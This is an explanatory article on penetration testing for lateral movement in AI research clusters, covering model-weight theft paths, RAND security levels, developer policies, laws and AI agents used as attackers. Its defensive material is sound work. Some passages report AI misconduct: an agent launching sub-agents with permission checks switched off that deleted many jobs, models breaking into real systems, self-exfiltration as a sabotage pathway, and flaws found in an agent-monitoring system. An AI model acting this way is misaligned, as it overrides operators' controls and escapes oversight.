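# Penetration testing for lateral movement in AI research environments, and the limits of automated vulnerability management

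## Research environments, model weights and lateral movement

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into defined computer systems in order to report their weaknesses before an intruder uses them. Some tests cover only what happens after a break-in. The testers start with control of one unimportant machine or account and find out how far they can get. Moving from one compromised system to another inside the same organisation is called lateral movement. Vulnerability management is a more routine process, in which an organisation continually lists its machines and programs, scans them for known flaws, ranks the findings, repairs the flaws and checks the repairs. Software does much of this work automatically.

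Penetration testing and vulnerability management are both older than modern AI. They matter to AI developers because a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. Companies that train large models keep these files on systems that many researchers, programs and AI agents use every day.

### Model weights and where the copies sit

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. OpenAI's May 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes them as sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a training program saves during training. Long training runs save many checkpoints so that a crash does not erase weeks of work.

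Companies that keep their weights private seldom publish checkpoint sizes. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, estimated that frontier models take up terabytes, based on outside estimates for GPT-4. Models with public weights can be measured directly. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported a download size of 1.56 terabytes. That is a little over half a byte per weight, which implies a compressed format. At two bytes per weight, a common precision in training, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes. A frontier-scale model can therefore fit on a portable drive, but it is large enough that transferring it over a network takes time and leaves traces. RAND considered this size an advantage for defenders.

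A thief who has the weights needs little else. The weights embody the computing power, data and years of algorithmic work that the developer paid for. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also need the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the director of the RAND centre behind the study added that the developer's safeguards no longer work after the theft. Nobody monitors a stolen copy, and the thief can train away its built-in refusals.

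Developers cannot simply lock model weights away, because research jobs need to use them. A training job has to load the weights onto the chips that update them, which OpenAI gave as the reason weights must be present on research infrastructure at all. An evaluation job loads a checkpoint to measure what the model can do. Inference servers, which run a finished or partly trained model to produce output, are found in research clusters as well as in customer-facing systems. Between jobs, the checkpoints are kept in shared storage. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025), the co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, reported that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into the data centres. Her account was informal and named no company. RAND observed that most uses of weights do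 not require free read access to the whole file, so developers could probably manage with fewer readable copies than they make for convenience.

### The parts of a research environment

A research environment consists of the clusters, storage, shared services and accounts that a developer uses to train, evaluate and experiment on models. Production systems, which serve customers, are separate. No AI company has published a full plan of its research environment, but two public descriptions overlap enough to give a fair picture. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a reference design for supercomputers in general. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) outlines the systems on which the company trains its frontier models.

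A researcher usually begins an experiment in a notebook, a web page where she writes code in short blocks and runs each block immediately on a machine in the cluster. Notebooks belong to what Guo and colleagues call the access zone, the only part of the system that connects directly to outside networks.

Her code depends on libraries that other people wrote. Machines in the cluster often have no direct route to the internet, so they fetch libraries from a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public software. Libraries tend to depend on other libraries. Guo and colleagues mention a data-mining package with 150 dependencies, most of which its users will never have looked at.

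A build system then assembles the code and libraries, runs tests and packs the result into a container, a bundle containing a program and most of what it needs to run. Build systems often hold credentials because they have to fetch code and deliver finished software. For this reason, OpenAI restricts who may start its infrastructure pipelines and requires more than one person to approve a change before it takes effect.

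The researcher submits the container to a job scheduler, which assigns it to free machines. Slurm is widely used on scientific clusters. Kubernetes, which OpenAI runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, schedules containers and also starts them, restarts them when they fail and enforces rules about what each may do. A scheduler runs with high privileges because it has to act on behalf of every user. Guo and colleagues warn that an intruder who took over a scheduler process could gain those privileges.

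Once the job is running, it needs passwords and keys to use other services. A secrets store holds these and releases them to authorised people and programs. The store relies on the cloud identity system, which records who every person and program is and what each may access. OpenAI uses Microsoft's Entra ID and an in-house service, AccessManager. Access to storage that contains model weights needs approval from several people and expires after a set time unless renewed.

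The last part is the storage, either a parallel file system, which spreads data over many servers for speed, or a set of cloud storage accounts. The job reads a checkpoint from storage and writes a new one back.

### Why research systems are looser than production

A production system runs a fairly short list of programs that engineers have reviewed, and it changes through a release procedure. In a research cluster, much of the code may be a few hours old. Guo and colleagues describe users who regularly modify and recompile their software, share it informally between teams, and may value security only to the extent that it does not slow the machine down.

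The technology reflects that priority. Some clusters let machines write directly into each other's memory because passing every message through the operating system takes too long, but that traffic then bypasses the operating system's protections. Wiping a machine between users' jobs removes data left in its memory and graphics chips, but leaves expensive hardware idle for a while. Malware scanners designed for laptops are too slow for a petabyte of files. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring how much each security tool slows the system before deciding whether to accept the slowdown. This is a sensible compromise, but it still leaves some protections out.

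In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", worse than other kinds of software, and blamed the rush to market. He said that the software built into graphics chips usually goes unaudited, and that the documentation of some widely used tools warns against using them where security matters. This is his expert judgement rather than a measured comparison, though his team had interviewed about thirty specialists for the RAND study.

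Untrusted code now also comes from the models. When a model writes a program during training or evaluation, the program must be run to test whether it works, and no person has read it first. After the July 2026 incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now requires stronger isolation for such workloads and for software that a model's output could compromise.

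Credentials spread for convenience. A team that shares one service account avoids a round of approvals whenever somebody joins, and a broad role is easier to request than the right narrow one. In 2024, OpenAI acknowledged the appeal of "broad, generic, and over-permissive roles" and used a language model to suggest more specific roles to employees who asked for access. Two years later, it was still removing potentially vulnerable shared services and reducing standing privileges, which remain in force even when nobody is using them. OpenAI did not say how many of either it had found.

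Researchers also have good reasons to want wide access to data. Somebody comparing twenty checkpoints must be able to read all of them, and the result of one experiment may call for data that nobody expected to need. Thiergart argued that the strict compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by more than they could bear.

Research environments also change quickly, which makes them hard to inspect. A nightly scan can miss a container that exists for only twenty minutes, and some auditing tools cannot inspect the contents of containers. OpenAI said that its infrastructure usually changes several times a day and that each change triggers an automatic configuration check. It also said that research sometimes makes exceptions to the rules "vital". It pairs those exceptions with compensating controls, which limit the harm from a weakness that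 remains.

The supercomputer evidence may apply only partly to AI companies. The 2024 NIST guide drew mostly on contributors from national laboratories and universities, while a commercial developer has more money for security, and its model weights clearly warrant protection. Controls are also looser in some parts of a cluster than in others. Guo and colleagues describe a management zone, where administrators work, with separate networks and extra checks on entry, and OpenAI's approval rules for weight storage are stricter than anything in the general design. Still, OpenAI's own list of repairs in 2026 matches the general diagnosis well. Official guidance has been slow to arrive. The 2024 guide called existing standards for such systems lacking, but Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) did not publish a set of 60 security controls adapted to clusters of this kind until May 2026. Their named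 uses include training AI models.

### From a notebook to the weight store

Suppose a researcher installs a small charting library that somebody has tampered with. The library runs inside her notebook with her permissions. This gives the intruder a foothold, which is the first machine, container or account under their control. From the notebook, the intruder can read her team's experiment logs but cannot yet open the storage that holds the company's best model.

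However, the notebook's container has more rights on its host machine than it needs, because an engineer once had to debug a driver there and nobody revoked them afterwards. The intruder uses these rights to take control of the whole machine. This is privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a system than the account in use was meant to have.

Other people's jobs share that machine. One of them is an automated evaluation, and its credential is readable to anyone who controls the host. With the credential the intruder signs in to the evaluation service, which runs elsewhere in the cluster, and so completes a step of lateral movement. The service scores every new checkpoint, so its account has permission to read the weight store. The intruder can now read it too. (He still has to get a terabyte or more out of the building, and limits on outbound traffic may stop him there.)

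The whole chain, from chart library to weight store, is an attack path. The tampered library is hostile code, the container's extra rights are left over, and the readable credential was stored insecurely. The evaluation account's access to the weights is intentional, because the service needs it to do its job. A defender who breaks any one link closes this path, though there may be others.

An attacker would have a shorter path on some clusters. Guo and colleagues note that, depending on the configuration, administrator rights on one computing machine may give the same rights on all of them. Many of the file systems also rely on the machines that connect to them to check permissions, so a rogue machine that connects can access all the data.

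The SolarWinds attack, which Nevo recounted to Rodriguez and Harris, shows the gap between gaining a foothold and reaching a target. In an operation that began in 2019, a group that analysts link to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in SolarWinds software updates, which 18,000 organisations installed. The attackers followed up in only about 200 of them, where they directed the intrusion by hand and their instructions included directions for spreading beyond the first machines. By one estimate, they went undetected for about 14 months.

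### Known and unknown flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. When someone reports one in published software, it normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that vendors, scanners and customers can all use to refer to the same flaw.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the vendor has a fix, which leaves the vendor zero days to prepare. Nevo described zero-days as very common and useful at every stage of an attack, from first entry to lateral movement and staying hidden. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that has a fix but remains open on systems whose owners have not installed it; the *n* is the number of days since the flaw became public. A zero-day becomes an n-day when the vendor publishes a fix.

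Many weaknesses in a research environment have no CVE. Guo and colleagues report that CVEs are not routinely published for the software that users of scientific clusters write themselves. Excessive permissions and misplaced passwords don't have CVEs either, because they belong to one organisation's setup rather than to a product that others could look up.

### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

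Companies often mention three kinds of security check in one breath, although they answer quite different questions.

| Check | What it takes in | What it does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A list of machines or software, and a catalogue of known flaws | Compares the two automatically, usually on a schedule | A list of possible flaws, often a long one |
| Penetration test | Defined systems, permission, and rules about what the testers may touch | Tries to break in and to combine weaknesses, within a fixed period | A report of the weaknesses and of how far they led |
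| Red-team exercise | A particular adversary to imitate, and a goal such as reaching the weights | Pursues the goal by stealth, often without the defenders' knowledge | An account of whether the attack worked, and of when the defenders noticed and what they did |

In the chart library story, a scan would probably have found none of the four links unless somebody had already reported the library. A penetration test that started from the notebook could have found the whole path if its rules let the testers leave the notebook's machine. A red-team exercise might have followed the same path and also recorded whether anybody noticed an evaluation account signing in from an unfamiliar place.

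OpenAI said in 2024 that a third-party consultancy had penetration-tested its research environment and that an internal red team carried out its own in-depth assessments. It did not name the consultancy or publish any findings, so outsiders cannot tell how far the testers got.

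## Why AI developers test research systems: threat levels, commitments and law

How demanding a penetration test should be depends on which attackers the developer wants to keep out. A research cluster that is safe from hobbyists may still be easy for a foreign intelligence service to breach. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* offered common terms for distinguishing such threats, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since referred to the study in their security policies.

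### RAND's attackers and attack vectors

The study divided attackers into five groups by their money, skills, staff and existing access. The weakest group consists of hobbyists, along with more experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately. The second consists of professionals who make a moderate effort against whatever looks easy. The third consists of criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The fourth covers the everyday operations of leading state-backed groups, which can run more than a hundred a year. The fifth and strongest covers the few operations that the most capable states treat as their highest priority.

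RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The team looked for evidence that each vector had been used in a real attack. Where it found none, it relied on experts who thought such attacks likely or knew of secret ones. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each group from 1 to 5, assuming that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the intruder closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. The scores are a rough average of the experts' opinions, which differed most about the strongest attackers. The experts rated eight vectors as probably beyond the three weaker groups but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones.

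Only one of the 38 vectors, which RAND called "expanding illegitimate access", comes close to lateral movement itself. RAND gave several real cases. Intruders at the Sands casino company broke into a poorly protected test server, took a senior engineer's credentials from it and used them to compromise the rest of the network. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide, collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to reach others. The thieves who stole customer data from the retailer Target first got in through the network access of its heating and ventilation contractor. The Sands case is the closest to an attack on a research cluster, since the intruders started from a test machine and gained a senior engineer's access.

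Attackers can also use passwords left in code, misconfigured permissions, a less guarded second copy of the weights, a weaker sign-in method that still works, or flaws in machine-learning software as single steps in an attack path. Experts RAND interviewed also worried about "break glass" access, which lets a few people in operations, legal or compliance roles reach encryption keys in an emergency. An intruder who takes over such an account can bypass most of the other defences at once.

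The scores rate each vector separately and, as RAND acknowledged, don't account for an attacker's ability to combine several into an attack path.

### What each security level asks of testers

Each group of attackers has a matching security level (SL), the protection a system needs to stop that group. The levels cover research environments as well as customer-facing systems, and each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

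| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Testing it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Internal reviews only |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Mandatory external reviews, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Continuing penetration tests, including of buildings; a well-funded, elite outside red team |
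| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Research into attacks on the interfaces to the weights; attempts to extract the weights, both automated and by hand; testers who know how intelligence agencies work |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for crucial unknown flaws |

The largest step is from SL2 to SL3. RAND said that a defender at SL3 must assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, because they are employees, hold zero-days or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. Testing only from outside the network would miss most of what such an attacker could do. The SL3 red team therefore gets expanded access, the design documents and the source code. It tests insider threats and pays particular attention to the weights and the sign-in systems. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND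 considered them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

RAND described these levels as a rough tool to inform a security team's judgement; they are not a certification scheme. It also said that nobody could yet achieve SL5 in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impractical.

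### Anthropic's standard and its exclusions

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a fairly detailed account of whom it defends its model weights against. The report accompanied Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it. Under the standard, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

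"Most attackers" covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, around ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days, and what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders.

Insiders are classed as basic or sophisticated by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has lasting access to them or can request temporary access. A researcher who loads checkpoints as part of her job is therefore a sophisticated insider, and preventing her from stealing one is outside the standard's scope. A criminal group that takes over her account remains in scope, but it starts with the same access as she does,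 so a defence that she could defeat may well fail against the group too. RAND similarly observed that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who impersonate them.

Anthropic considered six attack vectors for the standard. Four are ways to get in, through employees' devices, suppliers, physical premises or cloud services. The fifth is lateral movement and privilege escalation, and the sixth is taking the data out. The company said it had added more than 100 controls, and that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles.

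Both insiders and outsiders do the testing. Anthropic used red-team exercises to find oversights in its controls and said it would continue to engage "world-class" outside penetration testers and red teamers. The standard calls for periodic, broadly scoped, independent tests by renowned experts, and for an audit that samples the controls to see whether they work. Cloud partners that host the models must also run penetration tests. An earlier outside audit had led to what the company called important suggestions for improving the design of its controls, but Anthropic did not publish them, name the auditors or say how far any penetration tester had got. It did say that it still had to reduce the exceptions to its controls and shorten the time between introducing a risk and treating it, both of which matter a good deal for lateral movement.

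### The 2026 risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, kept the ASL-3 label but dispensed with some aspects of the lists of required controls in earlier policies, which the company said had proved "overly rigid". One of those lists had called for independent red-team tests. Anthropic's new account of weight security described ten controls for blocking or detecting attackers, including network segmentation to limit lateral movement, limits on outbound data and approval by a second employee. None of the ten tests whether the others work, and Anthropic did not say in that account whether it still considered itself bound to independent testing.

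Anthropic's exclusions stayed much the same, but its reason for them changed. In 2025, it left out the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. In February 2026, it instead cited the limits of its defences, saying that stopping sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

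The next report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covers the period to 15 July. An independent security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that the report lists the same ten controls and exclusions as the previous one and states more bluntly that no frontier developer currently meets the nation-state bar. Anthropic had attached caveats to six of the controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not identify the six controls. The company also expected security to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, attackers' abilities improve faster than defences mature, and each restriction on legitimate access to a model makes stealing it relatively more attractive.

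The ASL-3 scope lists only people and organisations as potential thieves, and omits the model itself. In February, Anthropic treated a model copying itself out of the company as one of eight sabotage pathways, and reported that some but not all of its coding agents ran in isolated environments. In August, it listed weight security among the measures that could block a misaligned model. An incident described in the commentary shows the risk of running agents on a research cluster. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and outdated instructions led it to launch further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared, and it had no monitoring record to confirm its belief that the agent had made an honest mistake. It has since added controls that would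 very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security controls for models that reach its "High" capability threshold, including threat modelling, layered defences and restricted access. Third-party auditors are supposed to validate these controls regularly. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not specify which attackers its commitments cover and which they exclude, so it is difficult to say whether controls that pass an audit would stop a particular kind of attacker, such as a state-backed group.

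Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, instead matches dangerous capabilities to recommended security levels expressed in RAND's terms. Readers can therefore tell which attackers each recommendation covers. SL2, for example, implies protection against opportunistic professionals but not insiders. The framework is less specific about testing, because aligning broadly with a RAND level does not commit the company to every test in the table above, and there is no published testing schedule that outsiders could use to check compliance.

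### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring tests. Its AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to comply. Developers sign the code voluntarily, but signatories must set a security goal specifying which attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. The security appendix lists red-teaming and external security reviews as ways to check those defences. A signatory that departs from a listed measure must achieve the same objective by other means. Signatories are therefore expected to test their defences, but they have considerable freedom to decide where the testers start and what they may access.

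California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law does not require penetration tests and, unlike the patching rules for US federal agencies, sets no repair deadlines. A developer that promises annual tests in its framework must carry them out, but one that makes only general commitments has more discretion. Developers may also redact details to protect cybersecurity. Anthropic said that it handles the law's requirements in documents separate from its risk reports, so the reports are not a full record of its legal compliance.

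Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond disclosure by providing for independent audits from 2028. An audit differs from a penetration test because an auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised without trying to get from a notebook to the weight store. The audits will reveal more about lateral movement if auditors see the testers' findings and check that the repairs worked.

### Do developers meet their own standards?

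One public argument over ASL-3 concerns the staff and executives of large cloud companies, who may be able to access the machines that run Anthropic's models in their data centres. In an online exchange, a critic argued that hundreds of people outside Anthropic, or perhaps only tens, had the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. If they counted as sophisticated insiders, ASL-3 excluded them from the threats it covers, and he thought few readers of the policy would realise this.

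An Anthropic employee disagreed. His impression was that the company was highly protected against everyone in scope, including partners' staff who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He added that calling an attacker out of scope did not mean Anthropic would dismiss a theft. But he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. The critic remained doubtful and saw no way to settle the matter.

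Neither man could point to a published test. A penetration test that began with an ordinary data-centre technician's access would provide evidence directly relevant to their disagreement, and outsiders would learn more from a summary of the result than from either man's impression. The definition of an insider would still need clarifying, because testing cannot establish whom a policy should cover.

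Two later disclosures give the sceptics some support, although neither involved stolen weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced three incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems, to a misconfiguration in an outside partner's evaluation environment. The company has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that filters Anthropic had introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026, eleven months later. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the logging that would have recorded what they flagged. These filters belong to the deployment half of ASL-3 and do not protect weights,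 but the lapse is a good argument for testing controls directly, since a company can in good faith list a safeguard that is switched off.

Outside reviewers have so far examined only some of these issues. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from the report's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but the reviewers stated that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. They examined an argument about how models behave and did not try to break into any systems.

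A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic has fixed some of them, but the public account does not give the number that remain or the time the repairs took.

### What developers do not publish

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the scope of a penetration test of its research environment: where the testers started, which systems they could touch, how long they had, or whether the weight store was a permitted target. Neither company has published the findings or said how long repairs took. Google DeepMind's framework does not provide this information either. Anthropic has given one response time, for an incident in April 2026 in which contractors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to its models. Anthropic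 contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors had been able to reach one unreleased model for about two weeks, but they did not access any weights.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help an intruder. Developers have less reason to withhold the number of tests they run each year, the kind of foothold the testers received, whether the testers reached the model weights, and the median time to repair what they found. Developers could publish these details after the repairs without describing any flaws.

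## How a lateral-movement penetration test is run, by people and by AI agents

Developers keep their own tests private, so the steps described here are the usual ones from other industries, adapted to a research cluster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates AI models for the British government, has published the results of a fairly similar test. It attacked a copy of its own research platform for two weeks and reported the results in July 2026 in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

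### Agreeing scope and authority

A test begins with written permission from someone with authority over the systems. Without it, the testers would break the law in most countries. An AI developer cannot give this permission for everything its researchers use, because it rents hardware from cloud companies and contractors run some of its services. It has to get the owners' consent or leave their systems out of the test.

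The same document lists the systems the testers may attack, the ones they must avoid, the dates, and the people to call if something breaks. It should also cover cases where the testers could reach systems outside the agreed scope. For example, if they find a password on an evaluation machine that probably opens a supplier's system, they should report the password without trying it.

These decisions partly determine the result. If the developer excludes its job scheduler because a fault there would stop everyone's work, the testers cannot find a path through it, but an intruder could still look for one.

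AISI avoided much of this difficulty by attacking a staging environment, a separate copy of the platform with no real data and no ordinary users. It said the findings applied equally to the live platform. That is credible for configuration mistakes, since AISI defines the platform in code and can build identical copies. But a staging copy is less likely to contain passwords that researchers left in notebooks or permissions that somebody granted in a hurry and forgot, because those accumulate as people use the live platform.

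### Protecting live training runs

A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If one machine crashes, the others may have to wait while engineers restart the job from the last checkpoint. A careless test that crashes a machine could therefore cost the developer a lot of money without revealing anything about its security.

Testers on such a cluster agree not to restart machines, flood the network with scans, or try techniques that might crash a machine running a job. They also leave checkpoints and shared libraries unchanged, since an altered file could damage a model without anyone noticing for weeks. The developer can reserve a few machines, configured like the rest, for the riskier steps. Someone on the training team needs to be able to stop the test immediately.

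Sometimes these rules block a step that the testers believe would work. The testers can then show that they hold the rights the step requires and ask the owners to grant them its result, such as an administrator account on a reserved machine. The test can continue from there, but the report should mark the step as granted because nobody has demonstrated it.

### Assumed breach and the starting position

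In an assumed-breach test, the developer gives the testers their foothold. The reasoning is that a patient intruder will eventually deceive an employee or find an unpatched machine, so most of the test should go to what an intruder can do once inside, which matters more. But the test doesn't measure how hard it is to get in. AISI gave its attackers an ordinary researcher's command-line access on a developer's virtual machine. Their goals were to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data or take credentials.

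A developer worried about its weights would want at least three starting positions.

| Starting position | Whom it represents | How to set it up safely | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researcher account | A thief with a stolen login, or a dishonest employee | Copy the permissions of a real researcher to a test account | Whether everyday permissions lead further than anyone intended |
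| Compromised package | Somebody who has tampered with public software | Put a harmless library on the package mirror that only reports where it ran and with what rights | Where installed code runs and which credentials it could read |
| Evaluation container | A model under test, or code that it wrote | Give a tester control of a container like those in daily use | Whether the container holds, and what its service accounts can open |

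A test that starts from a brand-new researcher account makes the defences look better than they are, because someone who has worked on several teams has usually kept a few permissions from each. Copying the permissions of a long-serving employee gives a fairer test.

### A harmless stand-in for the weights

Testers need to prove that they could have taken the model weights, without ever handling the real ones. As a target, the developer can create a file of random numbers with the size and format of a checkpoint, hide a short random phrase in it, and keep it in the weight store. Testers can then prove they read the file by quoting the phrase.

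The stand-in needs the same access rules as the real checkpoints. If the developer encrypts its checkpoints, it must encrypt the stand-in too, so that the testers also have to get access to the key. If an administrator puts the stand-in in a separate folder with looser permissions, reaching it doesn't show that the testers could have reached the real checkpoints.

The developer can test reading the file and sending it out of the cluster separately. A 5.6-terabyte checkpoint takes about twelve and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. Testers can start sending the random numbers to a machine the developer owns outside the cluster and record how much data leaves before a limit stops the transfer or somebody calls them.

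### Mapping and moving

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert red team's work as a loop. The team chooses a task, such as taking control of a server, and carries it out. It adds any access or knowledge it gains to what it already had, then chooses the next task. It stops when it has reached its goals or run out of time.

Much of the knowledge comes from mapping. From the first notebook, the testers list the machines they can contact, the storage they can read, and the permissions of the account they are using. Most of this is ordinary reading, which a researcher's own program might do, so it seldom disturbs anything. Every new account changes the map, and the testers therefore repeat the exercise after each move. (Software can also calculate possible routes from a list of machines and permissions, as a graph.)

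Published reports from other sectors show how testers tend to move between systems. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes an exercise in which a red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) got into a critical infrastructure organisation through a backdoor that an earlier security assessment had left on a web server. The server's account had excessive rights, so the team took over the whole machine. From there it could read a shared file system with the home folders of hundreds of users, because the organisation had switched off a default protection to suit some older systems. The folders contained 61 private keys and a file with a working password. The team then took control of the organisation's central sign-in system and several sensitive business systems.

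A research cluster could easily have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues warned that many cluster file systems rely on connecting machines to check permissions, and researchers keep keys in their home folders.

In another 2024 report, CISA described an exercise against a US federal agency. The team broke into one part of the network through an unpatched web server and took full control of that part, but could not cross into the Windows systems because it had no credentials for them. It got into those systems with a phishing email instead, then found unsecured administrator credentials that let it move freely around the Windows network and eventually into a partner organisation.

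Real intruders exploit the same weaknesses. Singer and colleagues recount that in the 2017 data theft from the credit agency Equifax, attackers entered through a web server flaw that had been public for two months. They found plain-text passwords on the server and used them to reach database servers, where they took data from 48 databases. Prompt patching would have fixed the flaw, but the passwords would still have been exposed to any intruder who got in another way. In all three cases the attackers spread mainly by using credentials and permissions.

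### Evidence, reporting and retesting

Testers log each action, with the time, machine and account used. The log lets the system's owners repeat each step, distinguish the testers from a real intruder active in the same week, and check what their alarms recorded at each moment. When AISI made this comparison, it found that a basic commercial alerting system had flagged none of its autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system had detected repeated attempts to assume credentials and some unexpected traffic.

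The most useful reports describe complete paths, not just separate flaws. They identify each link in a path, the team that owns it, and the links whose removal would also close other paths. Four medium-severity findings may each deserve little attention individually, but they are urgent if together they connect a notebook to the weight store.

Before they leave, the testers remove their accounts and tools. CISA's team got in through a predecessor's failure to do so.

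After the repairs, the testers repeat the original path and then try close variants of it. Suppose the engineers revoked the evaluation credential that the testers had used, but the service still writes its credentials where anyone who controls the host can read them. The next job will put a new credential in the same place, so a retest that tries only the old one will pass even though the path is still open.

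### What a result proves

When testers follow a path to the stand-in, they prove that the path existed on that day and in that configuration, so nobody needs to estimate how likely it was to exist. The owners can still argue about whether a real intruder would have found the path or used it unnoticed.

Owners learn much less when the testers find no path, because a test covers only a sample of the possible attacks, limited by time, scope and the testers' skill. *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023) describes a team that moved undetected between several sites of a large critical infrastructure organisation. Multifactor authentication stopped the team from entering one sensitive system. The team had a workable plan for entering another but ran out of time. If the organisation had counted only the systems the team entered, it would have considered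 both safe, although only the first had resisted an attack.

How useful a clean result is therefore depends on how hard the testers tried. The report can list the number of days they spent, their starting positions, the systems left out, the steps the owners granted and the ideas the testers did not get round to. A clean result also goes out of date. If infrastructure changes several times a day, as OpenAI's does, a year-old test was run on a rather different system.

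### Incalmo and the first AI testers

Human red teams are expensive, so most organisations can afford only occasional exercises. This is the main reason to use AI agents, which are language models that run commands, read the output and decide what to do next.

Early AI agents were poor at lateral movement. Singer and colleagues found that existing systems wasted effort on irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong, and relied on fragile ways of controlling the machines they had taken over. Their working memory also filled up with old output. Even with a prompt that a security expert helped write, agents carried out only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model.

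With Incalmo, a toolkit by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, the model chooses a general task, such as scanning a network or infecting a machine, and specialised programs carry it out. Other programs record the information the agent has gathered and the machines it controls. In the first results, which Anthropic published with the university, models using Incalmo fully compromised five of ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines and partly compromised four others. Without it, none completed an attack, and the most any of them did was steal a single file.

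A later version of the study used 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. Incalmo reached at least one critical machine or set of data in 37 of them, while the best earlier system, using the same model, did so in 3. The successful attacks used only known vulnerabilities, took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each. Anthropic acknowledged that the networks in the first study had no active defences and that the researchers had built some of the tools with those networks in mind.

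### The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step range

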